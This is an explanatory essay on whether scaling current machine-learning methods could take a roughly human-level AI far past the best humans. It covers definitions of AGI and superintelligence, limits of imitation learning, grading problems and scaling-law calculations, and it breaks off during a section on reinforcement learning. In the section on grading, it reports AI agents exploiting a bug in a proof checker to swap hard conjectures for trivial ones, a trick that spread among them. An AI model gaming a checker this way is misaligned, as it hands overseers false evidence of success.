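# Would scaling known machine-learning techniques take a roughly human-level AI system far past the best humans?

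## The question and the terms needed to state it

Most of today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems are built in the same way. Developers take a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and tune those numbers on enormous amounts of text and other data. They then train the network further on tasks, and give it tools and time to reason as it works. For about a decade, putting more computation and data into this method has produced more capable systems. A system that matches people across most intellectual work is called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and one that far exceeds them is called superintelligence. Researchers have not settled how wide the gap between the two is, or whether more computation and data would be enough to get from one to the other.

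Suppose a developer has an AI system that writes, tests and repairs software about as well as the median software engineer. Without inventing a new kind of AI, the developer trains a successor with ten or a thousand times the computation, lets it reason for longer about each problem and gives it better tools. The successor might be slightly worse than the best engineer alive, or slightly better. It might also build things that no engineer could build, even with unlimited time. "Superhuman programmer" would describe both a system slightly better than the best engineer and one far better, so the question needs more precise terms.

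In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) gave the question its classic form. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His case for expecting AI+ soon after AI rests on the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it so that it makes more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since people don't get more intelligent children by reproducing better. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron has a similar limit, because past some point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original brain. Chalmers expected machine learning to be different, since people could improve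 the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. These are separate changes, and the engineer example mainly concerns the second. An extendible method yields AI+ by stipulation, but the argument leaves open how much extending it takes.

### Human level, and which humans

A *weakly human-level system* is an AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a median professional. The *human range* on a task is the span of performance from a beginner or median person to the best person alive.

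*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, places AGI near this starting point, at median human level on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, on virtually every kind of task. The ASI must also do the work in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, so they cannot build an ASI themselves. Programs that beat everyone in one domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo, do not qualify.

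The gap between those two levels is wide. An AI engineer that was far better than every living engineer could still be outperformed by a large software company given a decade to work, and so fall short of ASI. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably count as a form of superintelligence, but they don't name this form. The engineer question is mostly about systems in this unnamed middle range.

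The standard deviation (SD), a unit of spread, gives a rough measure of the distance. If ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), a person one SD above the median is at about the 84th percentile, and the best of ten million engineers is about 5.2 SD above the median engineer. Google DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" scale, from Morris and her co-workers (2023), has a wide gap between its top two levels. As *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes the scale, a "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A system reaches the highest level, "Superhuman", only if it outperforms every human. The 99th percentile is only 2.3 SD above the median, so a system could reach Virtuoso and still be less than halfway from the median engineer to the best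 of ten million. Real skill may not follow a bell curve, especially at the extremes, so these figures are only illustrative.

What counts as "roughly human-level" also depends on which humans are the reference group. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions of AGI by performance often leave "human" unspecified, so a claim can succeed by relying on a favourable comparison group that is never stated. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The choice of group matters greatly for programming, because the median adult cannot program. If one adult in fifty were a software engineer, and every engineer programmed better than everyone else, the median engineer would be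 at the 99th percentile of adults. Scaling that took a system from the level of the median adult to that of the median engineer would be impressive, but it would reveal little about progress beyond that level.

The top of the human range is also hard to measure, because a sample of people probably won't include, for example, the world's best engineer. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on ten cognitive faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and reporting the share of the human sample that it beats on each. They warn that even a 99th-percentile score on all ten would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability.

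"Human-level" is also ambiguous about cost. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies questions about the future of AI, distinguishes a machine that can do what a human does at any price from one that can do it at a human price. A system that matched a median engineer for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level in the "any price" sense, but nobody could afford to run a thousand copies. AI Impacts also considers how many skills the machine must have. If it must be at least as good as a human at every skill, it will be far better than humans at many of them by the time it qualifies. No single person meets that standard either, since nobody performs as well as every other person on all tasks (AI Impacts, *Will Superhuman AI be created?*, 2022). Starting from "most tasks" and "median professional" avoids a definition that would make the first human-level system superhuman almost automatically.

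### Better, faster or more numerous

"More capable" can mean three things, and more computation can produce each of them. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the subject, called them quality, speed and collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, compares them to baking better cakes, baking a cake faster, and baking more cakes.

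An AI software engineer of median ability that ran a hundred times faster would get through a year's work in under four days, but it would still produce a median engineer's design. A thousand copies of it could check a thousand modules of a program at once. They would help much less with a decision that one mind has to consider as a whole, because copies can only share work that divides into parts, and they have to spend time communicating. The guide gives the simpler example of finding a fact on the internet. A person at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. Higher quality means seeing a solution that the median engineer would not see at any speed, and there is no obvious way to multiply quality by ten.

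Copies of a program have some advantages over a human team. As Genewein and colleagues note, a developer can duplicate the program along with what it has learned, pause and restart it, and pool the experience of all its copies.

Researchers disagree about whether speed and copies should count at all. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues, who think a plateau near human level is unlikely, at least for collectives, imagine millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's. They find it hard to argue that such a collective would fall short of superintelligence, even though no single instance would be above human level. Both positions are defensible because they answer different questions. A customer who wants a large program finished by Friday has no reason to care whether quality,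 speed or copies made that possible, while someone asking whether AI will have ideas that people cannot have cares only about quality. Evidence that copies or speed help is therefore weak evidence about quality, and a forecast that "AI will far exceed humans" is hard to assess until its author says in which respect.

### The known techniques and their units

*Known techniques* are the methods in ordinary use today: larger training runs, more data, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, more copies and better surrounding software.

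*Training* means adjusting a network's parameters to improve its outputs. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Even openly published collections of training text reach about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words). *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Growth in compute is easiest to count in tenfold increases. For example, going from 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP is three tenfold increases.

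In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it toward the attempts that scored well. For example, if a model writes sixteen versions of a function and three pass the tests, the algorithm makes outputs like those three more likely. RL used to be a small final step in training, but Genewein and colleagues report that the stages after pretraining, which often consist of artificial RL tasks, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more.

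*Inference compute* is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question or do a task. A developer can increase it a hundredfold without changing the model's parameters, either by letting the model's reasoning run a hundred times as long or by having it write a hundred solutions and keeping the best.

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, retries and a division of labour. Scaffolds complicate comparison with people. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use and because the parts are hard to separate. They acknowledge an odd result: a model becomes "more intelligent" when someone improves its scaffold, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Human engineers also adopt new tools, including AI, so the human standard keeps changing. Genewein and colleagues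 keep it fixed by defining AGI relative to what individuals can do today.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a developer uses ten times as much compute, and better algorithms reach the same performance with a third of the compute previously needed, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

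A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates a model's error or score to its compute, size or data. The curve is usually a power law, error = a × C^(−b), where C is compute and researchers estimate a and b from experiments. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the error by the same factor. If that factor were 0.8, a thousandfold increase would multiply the error by 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half. The formula doesn't show how many SDs of engineering skill that reduction would be worth.

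Two routes to greater capability fall outside the known techniques. One is a new paradigm, such as a different architecture or way of learning. The other is self-improving research, in which AI systems take over the work of designing better AI systems. Genewein and colleagues also treat both as pathways distinct from scaling. The boundary is blurry in places, because gains in algorithmic efficiency are themselves research results. But according to Genewein and colleagues, these gains come largely from many small changes that add up, so they belong with the known techniques. AI that did such work faster would mainly bring the next tenfold increase sooner, and how much capability that increase would add is a separate question.

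The question also assumes that a roughly human-level system already exists. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that current techniques are not enough to reach even median human level, and that they lack, among other things, a way for a model to keep learning after its training ends. If developers need such an addition to reach human level, it will be a known technique by the time they get there, but nobody can yet measure how scaling would affect it.

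### Uneven abilities

Real AI systems fall at different points in the human range on different tasks. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe frontier models that reach expert level on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. Researchers call such systems jagged, a word that O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces to a 2023 paper on the "jagged technological frontier" and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "jagged intelligence" a year later.

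Graduate-level science questions are a current example of the high end. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the bounded, well-specified tasks on which AI systems passed documented expert baselines between 2023 and 2026. Learning on the job is an example of the low end. A trainee who hears on Monday that the test server drops connections will usually still know it on Friday. A current model's parameters do not change after training, so it can use that information later only if its scaffold saves a note and adds it to the model's input. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* identifies memory as a weak spot that had improved very little while reading, mathematics and general knowledge improved fast.

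With such a jagged profile of abilities, AI may not reach "human level" on any single day. The policy researcher Helen Toner observes that if progress had been smooth, AI might have met the various definitions of AGI at about the same time, but that jaggedness could now make it meet them at very different times. Serious people announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still think it is a decade or more away.

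The engineer example needs adjusting because a system's skills can be uneven. By the time its weakest relevant skill matches the median engineer's, its strongest may have exceeded the best engineer's for years. Scaling could then greatly improve the strong skills but barely improve performance on the whole job, if the weak skill keeps holding up the work. For example, a system that writes superb code but cannot retain what the team decided last week needs a person working with it, no matter how much its code improves.

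## Arguments from principle for and against a limit near human level

Some researchers expect AI to stop improving near the human level, and others see no reason why it should. Much of the disagreement is older than today's systems and rests on general premises about brains, computers and learning. Such premises can be used to show that a limit exists or that a supposed limit doesn't. They are much less useful for estimating how capable a system would become, such as how many standard deviations above the median engineer a larger training run would take it.

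### Room above the human range

AI Impacts argues that a system that performs substantially better than people is very likely possible. Its premises are that human brains exist, so human-level intelligence is physically possible; that nobody knows of a reason to think brains are close to the maximum; and that machines have some built-in advantages over brains.

Hardly anyone disputes that brains prove human-level intelligence possible. The premise that the maximum lies well above human level is weaker, because it rests on the lack of a known limit. AI Impacts says it has not seen a careful accounting of how many tasks leave room for improvement. The constraints on how brains evolved do provide some positive evidence, though. Brains had to use little energy and be small enough for birth. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre can draw many megawatts and fill as much space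 as its owner can afford. The best human brain may therefore be at the limit of what an animal could sustain, which need not be close to the maximum possible.

However, constraints can also help. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that people think in deep, compact abstractions because they can take in and pass on information only slowly. A machine that reads several books in seconds needs such abstractions less and may never form them. Genewein and colleagues answer that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, but leave open whether that is enough.

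The premise about machine advantages usually rests on a hardware comparison from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at hundreds of metres a second, about a million times slower than light. The skull limits the size of a brain, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Computers also don't tire, and the software they run can be edited and copied.

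These ratios compare components rather than whole minds. A large language model needs billions of operations to produce a single token, so a clock that ticks ten million times faster does not make thought ten million times faster. Most of the advantages also concern speed, memory and number of copies rather than quality of thought. Size is the most closely related to quality, since a larger network can store more and represent more complicated patterns, but the fact that a computer can be bigger than a human skull doesn't show how much better the network's ideas would be.

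### DeepMind's "no human ceiling" assumption

Some developers already plan on the basis that AI will pass the human level. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list "no human ceiling" among their assumptions. They see no fundamental obstacle that would limit systems built in roughly today's way to human-level capabilities, so they treat more powerful systems as a serious possibility. Later they make the stronger claim that AI capabilities will not stop advancing once they match those of the most capable humans. The cautious version is easier to defend, and a safety team has good reason to prepare for something even if it merely cannot rule it out.

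In a footnote they give two reasons. First, automating what people can already do and running it at much larger scale and speed could produce results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish. Second, AI systems could work directly with kinds of data that people cannot grasp natively. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which they credit with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. The first reason is about doing more work faster, at least at first, while AlphaFold is evidence that AI can do qualitatively better work, though in one narrow field. An AI system working as an engineer might gain a similar edge if it could read a million lines of execution logs as easily as a person reads a paragraph.

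The assumption also matters less to Shah and colleagues' strategy than its name suggests. They designed the strategy for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and they leave the new risks of superintelligence to later work. The strategy assumes that AI will surpass its human supervisors, even if only narrowly, and that they will then struggle to judge its work.

### The theoretical maximum

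There is a mathematical theory of the best possible learner, which its developers call universal AI. It starts from a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both now among Genewein's co-authors. An agent's score is its average success over every task that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V is the agent's expected total reward in each one. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's has about a thousandth of the other's weight.

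AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted in the same way, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the current weights. A specialised program can still beat it at a particular task, but not on average.

AIXI supports the case against a limit in two ways. On the Legg–Hutter scale, intelligence is a continuum with a defined top, and nothing about the scale makes the human level a stopping point. Some computable approximations to AIXI are also guaranteed to improve with more computation. Genewein and colleagues see the current practice of training a very large network to predict varied data as a limited approximation of AIXI's ideal predictor, and say a developer could add planning and search to it. They think this lends some support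 to the idea that pretraining and fine-tuning could go quite far, but they call the argument neither complete nor conclusive.

Nobody can derive a rate of progress from the theory. AIXI is incomputable, and brute-force approximations need enormous increases in computation for modest gains. There are 2^n programs of n bits, so a search that covers programs ten bits longer has to try about a thousand times as many. The score also averages over all computable worlds, including many that are irrelevant to human concerns. Because K can't be calculated in general, nobody can place a median engineer or the best engineer on the scale, or work out how many tenfold increases in compute separate them.

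### From possible to reachable

Even if far better minds are possible, it takes a further argument to show that people can build one, and another to show that they can do so with known techniques.

AI Impacts considers whether a superhuman mind, if physically possible, could also be built. The exact arrangement of water in Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes was physically possible, since it happened, but nobody could reproduce it, because nobody could write a usable description of it and tiny errors would soon push the water off course. AI Impacts sees no sign that either difficulty applies to building a superhuman mind. It adds that current AI already does many human-like tasks at some level, so it would be surprising if doing them better required utterly different methods. This is a reasonable argument that somebody will eventually build such a mind by some method.

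We can infer little from this about known techniques, because a method can improve for years and still have a ceiling of its own. Genewein and colleagues explain that every practical learning system has built-in assumptions that narrow the range of solutions it searches, which makes learning feasible but can also rule out the best solutions. A simple example is a fixed context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A model with a million-token window cannot use a fact that appeared two million tokens ago, however much compute went into its training, unless its scaffold brings the fact back. Shah and colleagues mention a less obvious possible limit: current architectures sacrifice some capacity for long sequential reasoning so that developers can train them in parallel.

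Genewein and colleagues conclude that individual models will probably need new ideas as well as more compute to keep improving, though large groups of models might need only more compute. In Chalmers' terms, the open question is whether today's method is extendible far enough, and each argument for a limit is based on something that might prevent this.

### Imitating people

In pretraining, a model reduces its error by matching what people wrote. A perfect imitator of median engineers would write median code, with the usual mistakes. More compute would only make the imitation more exact, so scaling would bring the model closer to human level but not past it.

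Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Transcendence*. If a model learns from k experts who all answer the same range of questions, and it reproduces their mixture of answers exactly, its average reward is the mean of theirs, (R₁ + … + R_k)/k, which cannot exceed the best expert's average reward.

A language model that imitates people can outperform them if a setting called temperature is turned down. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation and normally picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. At a low temperature, it almost always picks the most probable one. Suppose that in some chess position each player finds the right move 60% of the time and otherwise makes one of many different blunders. An exact imitator also finds the right move 60% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it plays that move almost every time. The effect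 is like taking a vote among the players, which filters out their individual errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small networks of 50 million parameters on transcripts of human games from the website Lichess. The networks learned only to predict the next character and never received the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. A player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% of the available points. Each network played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths.

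At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of roughly 1500. At normal temperature, neither surpassed the players it was trained on. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, presumably those where a weak player tends to make a losing mistake. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature, probably because the stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player can be thought of as a noisy 1500-rated player, but that the same relationship does not hold between 1500 and 2000.

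So a model trained by imitation can surpass its teachers. But the gain was about 450 to 500 points with the weakest teachers, about 200 with the middle group and nothing with the strongest. This trend suggests that a system that has already learned from the world's best engineers would gain little in this way. Zhang and colleagues also state that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

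A model can outdo its teachers by combining their specialist knowledge, as well as by voting. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew part of it. They trained language models on text produced by these experts. When the experts made independent errors, a model trained on 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly, although each expert got only 20% of the facts right. When the experts were specialists, a model could still come close to perfect accuracy even if each expert got as little as 1% of the facts right. This required many specialists who wrote mostly about what they knew. A chatbot that can discuss both cryptography and international law has this kind of advantage over any one person.

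Combining knowledge was much harder. Suppose one expert knows which city is the capital of a country, and another knows who founded that city. Neither can say who founded the country's capital. The model scored 34% on such questions, against 20% for a simple shortcut, and more varied phrasing of the training text raised the model's score to 37%. It scored above 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues saw limited improvement from larger models in preliminary runs, and they cite earlier work in which the gap between knowing the parts and combining them did not shrink with scale. Their framework also does not cover discovering skills that none of the experts has, which is the case that matters most for exceeding the best people in quality.

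Even so, a system with every specialist's knowledge and hardly any careless mistakes would beat the best engineer at many jobs.

A bolder reply is that predicting text can require knowing more than the people who wrote it knew. The page *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* from If Anyone Builds It illustrates this with the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws behind them. An AI trained to predict each number in his journal would do better the more accurately it could work out where Mars would be, so training would favour whatever parts of it capture how planets move. The AI would not be limited by Brahe's ignorance of those laws.

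The example shows that the training goal sets no ceiling at the author's level, but not that training will find the laws. Astronomers before Kepler predicted the planets' positions fairly well with elaborate systems of circles, and a network could likewise fit the numbers without learning any general principle. *If Anyone Builds It* itself mentions studies in which language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. It calls modern models "not quite there yet", but notes that they had begun to do some new mathematical work.

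The imitation argument applies to only some of the known techniques. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for writing code that passes tests, whether or not any person could have written that code. Go programs have surpassed the best human players by playing against themselves, without learning from any human games. A limit on imitation would therefore limit pretraining, but not necessarily what a developer can add afterwards.

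### New concepts

Genewein's co-author Alexander Lerchner proposes a deeper obstacle, the abstraction barrier. Current models are very good at recombining concepts that people have already put into words, but may be unable to form basic new concepts from raw experience. Lerchner argues that computation cannot do this without an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality.

Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models use, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model would reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. If that is right, rapid gains on benchmarks may reflect mastery of what people already know, and a model's superhuman results may come only from its speed and memory.

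The example sets a very high bar. No one before Newton reached general relativity either, and physicists needed more than two centuries after him, and much better instruments, to get there. A fairer test would give the model the books and observations Newton had and see whether it could do what he did. The model might well fail that test, so this objection weakens the example more than the hypothesis.

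AlphaFold gives a better reason for doubt. It learned largely from data about proteins, and if Shah and colleagues are right about what it learned, a network has already formed useful abstractions that no person has. The barrier would then depend on the training data rather than on computation itself. Known techniques already include training on measurements and on the results of actions in simulated or real environments. New mathematical constructions found by AI systems are weaker evidence, because a new result need not involve a new concept.

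Genewein and colleagues also fall back on their argument about very large groups of AI systems, but in doing so they concede the point about quality. If an engineer lacks a concept, it is not obvious that a thousand copies of that engineer would come up with it.

A system that can form new concepts would still have to test them against the world. Chemical reactions take time, and nobody can simulate a living organism precisely enough to replace experiments. In some fields, this would slow progress to the pace of laboratory work, but it would not limit the system to the level of the best scientist.

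### Grading superhuman work

Reinforcement learning can work without a person showing the right answer, but it needs a grade for every attempt. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. To train a generally superhuman system, developers would need a grader that nobody knows how to build. It would have to be fast and detailed, cover a broad range of abilities, and still work when the answers are better than any person's.

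A flawed grader can also misdirect training, because strong optimisation exploits its flaws. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Using that checker to train a model would have rewarded the model for exploiting the bug.

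The best reply is that checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Suppose an AI system rewrites a program to make it twice as fast. The system's developers can test and time the new version even if none of them could have written it or can follow how it works. A proof checker can likewise verify a mathematical proof that people could not have found or cannot follow. Competitions between AI systems need no human judge, because the rules determine which side wins. In such areas, the evaluation problem sets no limit near human level, provided that the check is sound.

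Much of an engineer's work has no such check. For example, it takes five years to find out whether a design will still be easy to change in five years. Shah and colleagues hope to use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, a family of methods they call amplified oversight. They think this could work for systems moderately stronger than the overseer, even if it would not work for superintelligence. If it does, training could go somewhat past the best human judgement on such questions, though how far is unknown.

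Human experts also need feedback to perform well. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters perform well, while clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon learn whether they were right. In fields without good feedback, experienced practitioners may be hardly better than novices. An AI would also lack good feedback in those fields, although it might partly make up for this by pooling the outcomes of far more cases than any one practitioner sees. It also would not have to be very good to beat human experts in fields where they perform badly.

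### Tasks with little room at the top

People already do some tasks about as well as they can be done. A careful adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no intelligence could play it better. AI Impacts adds everyday tasks in which people already get most of the available value, such as choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number. An AI can do these faster or more cheaply, but not much better.

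Prediction may have a similar ceiling for a different reason. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. If the error doubles every two days, measurements ten times as accurate would extend a useful forecast by less than a week, and the next tenfold improvement would add only the same again. Sotala describes a broader argument, by Lawrence and another writer, Anderson, that past some point extra intelligence brings little benefit because the number of possibilities to consider grows too fast. If human societies are as hard to predict as the weather, an AI's advantage in politics or business might be small. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that its advantage in forecasting geopolitical events will be small.

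Sotala accepts that the limits are real, but points out that a limit on prediction does not mean people are close to it. The best human forecaster may be using only a small part of the available information. The ceiling has to be judged separately for each task, and most jobs mix different kinds of tasks. An engineer's job might include correcting a spelling mistake in a menu, which leaves no room to excel, and designing the system behind it, which may leave a lot.

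Theory is of little help in locating these ceilings. Genewein and colleagues note that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because there are far too many possible games to search. Yet programs play extremely well with a tiny fraction of the computation that search would require. They suggest that for many problems, we may only be able to learn how good a practical approximation can be by finding one and running it.

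## Scaling experiments on language models

Nobody can work out from theory how far today's methods will go, so researchers have tried to measure it. In a scaling experiment, they train many models that differ mainly in compute, record how well each one does, and fit a curve to the results. The curves for language models are unusually regular. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they have held across six tenfold increases in model size, and developers and investors have relied on them for major decisions. But the curves show either prediction error or the share of test problems a model solves, and it is hard to infer engineering skill from those measures, so they don't directly settle the engineer question.

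### How pretraining error falls with compute

A language model's pretraining error, which researchers call the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error would be 0.69 if p were always one half, and 2.30 if p were always one tenth.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) reported the best-known early sweep in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the error by only a few percent. The error followed a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, provided that the other two were not limiting it. For compute the exponent was 0.050, so ten times the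 compute multiplied the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. This trend held over eight tenfold increases in compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the top of their range, though they pointed out that the error must eventually level off somewhere above zero.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to use more compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) summarises their advice: with ten times the compute, make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. This advice turned out to be wrong, and the 2022 paper attributes part of the error to the training schedule. Developers make smaller and smaller adjustments to a network as training goes on, and the schedule for this should match the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run, which understated how well short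 runs could do and distorted the comparison between adding parameters and adding data. Most of their models were also very small.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate the best way to split compute between model size and training data. First, they held model size fixed and varied how long the model trained. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied model size within each. As size increased, the error fell and then rose, because models that were too small lacked capacity and those that were too large had seen too little text. The size with the lowest error was the best for that budget. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results. All three methods led to roughly the same advice, which was to increase parameters and data in about equal proportion.

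DeepMind tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Its compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, so the advice held well outside the range it was based on.

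### Working out what a tenfold increase buys

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, which even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from its limited training. A and B set how large these two terms are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The two terms make up the reducible error, the only part that scaling can remove.

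The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND. Minimising L for a given C makes N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), and both reducible terms then shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With these constants the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible error, the part that scaling can remove, by 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70, a reduction of about 30%.

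The published constants in Chinchilla's formula were slightly off. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of dots in a published chart. With the published constants, the formula fitted those points badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the lead researchers on the original work later confirmed that the main cause was a fitting program that averaged a quantity it should have summed, and so stopped too early. Rounding the exponents for publication added to the error. The replication's corrected fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, and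 it brings the best ratio back to about 20 tokens per parameter.

With the corrected exponents, the same calculation gives 0.178 instead of 0.154, so ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible error. The table applies both fits to a model of Chinchilla's size.

| | Published fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Reducible error at Chinchilla's size | 0.25 | 0.16 |
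| Reducible error after 10 times the compute | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Cut in reducible error, 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Cut in reducible error, 1,000 times the compute | 65% | 71% |
| Cut in total error, 10 times the compute | 3.8% | 2.7% |

The two fits give similar percentages but differ on how much error was left to remove. The correction raised the estimated floor by 0.13, a large change given that a 2022 model was already within a quarter of a point of the floor. In the corrected fit, ten times the compute raises the probability that the model typically gives to the right token (a geometric mean) from 13.9% to 14.6%, and no amount of scaling could raise it above 16.2%. Whether that is a small gain depends on what the remaining error consists of, which can't be determined from the formula.

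A scaling curve's close fit to experimental results is weak evidence about what happens far beyond the range of those experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their results, so extrapolating from their smallest models gave a different answer than extrapolating from their largest. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes their fitting method as still widely used, but other formulas now compete with theirs, the Chinchilla formula. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a rival on several collections of training runs. On one full collection, the two formulas had nearly equal errors when extrapolated furthest. On a sparser selection of the same runs, the Chinchilla formula still accounted for about 95% of the variation in the data it had been fitted to, but its far extrapolations had about six times the rival's error. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited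 range and add that simple ones sometimes break down.

Test scores measure ability more directly than prediction error does, and they also rise with compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results on six benchmarks from about 7,000 model versions released between 2022 and 2026. They estimated the upper edge of the scores that models with a given pretraining budget had achieved, rather than varying compute themselves. On each benchmark, this edge formed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute. When they checked curves fitted to earlier models against later ones, the edge had barely moved on four of the six benchmarks. In mathematical reasoning it kept rising, so by 2026 the same pretraining compute could support a better score than before. The most likely reason is what developers do after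 pretraining, above all reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning curves and their ceilings

Developers scaled up RL before anyone had measured how it scales. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest systematic study and used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. In most of the experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 53,000 mathematics problems. It generated sixteen attempts at each problem, and an automatic check marked them right or wrong. The researchers regularly measured the share of correct attempts on 1,000 problems kept out of training.

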